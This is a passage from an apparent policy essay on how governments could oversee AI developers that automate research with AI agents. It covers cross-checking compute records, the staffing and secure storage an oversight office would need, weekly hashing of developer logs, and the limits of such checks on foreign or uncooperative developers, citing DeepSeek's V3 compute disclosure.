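Cross-checking reveals only large discrepancies. A few hundred chips can run thousands of agents, and officials would not notice that few chips in a cloud bill. Cross-checking also works much better for compute than for decisions. Cloud providers and power companies hold records that can help show how a developer uses its chips, but nobody outside the company has a record of who chose the next training run. To find that out, a government would have to rely on auditors, testimony and whistleblowers.

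### Staff and secure storage

Repeating METR's work at five developers would take about six investigators. A government might also want two analysts per developer for the quarterly reports and cross-checks, bringing the total to about 16 people. With lawyers, accountants and security staff, the whole office might need 25 to 30. This is a rough estimate, but the cost would be tiny compared with what the developers spend on compute.

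Congress has little of this expertise. It closed its technology research office in 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran 2026) argues that Congress should rebuild it. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research. Such a committee could keep specialist staff and confidential files in one place, though Congress would have to give it subpoena power. Officials with access to the data should also not be allowed to trade AI companies' shares, because a developer's quarterly figures could affect share prices.

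If five developers each reported fifty figures per quarter, the reports would contain only 10,000 numbers after ten years, and a government could keep them on a few computers with no internet connection. Job logs and agent transcripts are far larger and contain the research itself, so it would be safer to leave them with the developer and inspect them there.

To stop a developer from secretly rewriting its logs before an inspection, the government could collect a cryptographic hash of them every week. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone edits the file, but reveals nothing about the contents. Inspectors could later recalculate the hash from the developer's logs and check that it matched the one collected earlier. A hash can't show that the logs were accurate when it was made, so officials would still need to compare the logs with outside records.

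### Developers abroad or unwilling to cooperate

A developer within the government's jurisdiction can still delay a demand for data in court for months, refuse voluntary audits or pay a small fine instead of complying. It could also move part of its research to a foreign data centre. The cloud bills might then go to a subsidiary, and officials would have to ask another country for the power and payroll records.

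A government has even less power over a foreign company. American officials can't make a Chinese developer fill in a quarterly form or show its logs to an auditor. They can estimate its chip supply from trade data and satellite images, and if it rents chips from an American cloud provider, they may be able to get the bills. If it releases a model's weights, anyone can test what the model can do. None of this would show whether an AI agent or a person designed the company's experiments.

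Voluntary disclosures from abroad can also omit the compute used for research. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the compute for the final training of its V3 model, about 2.8 million chip-hours worth roughly $5.6 million. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, the work that AI agents would be most likely to take over.
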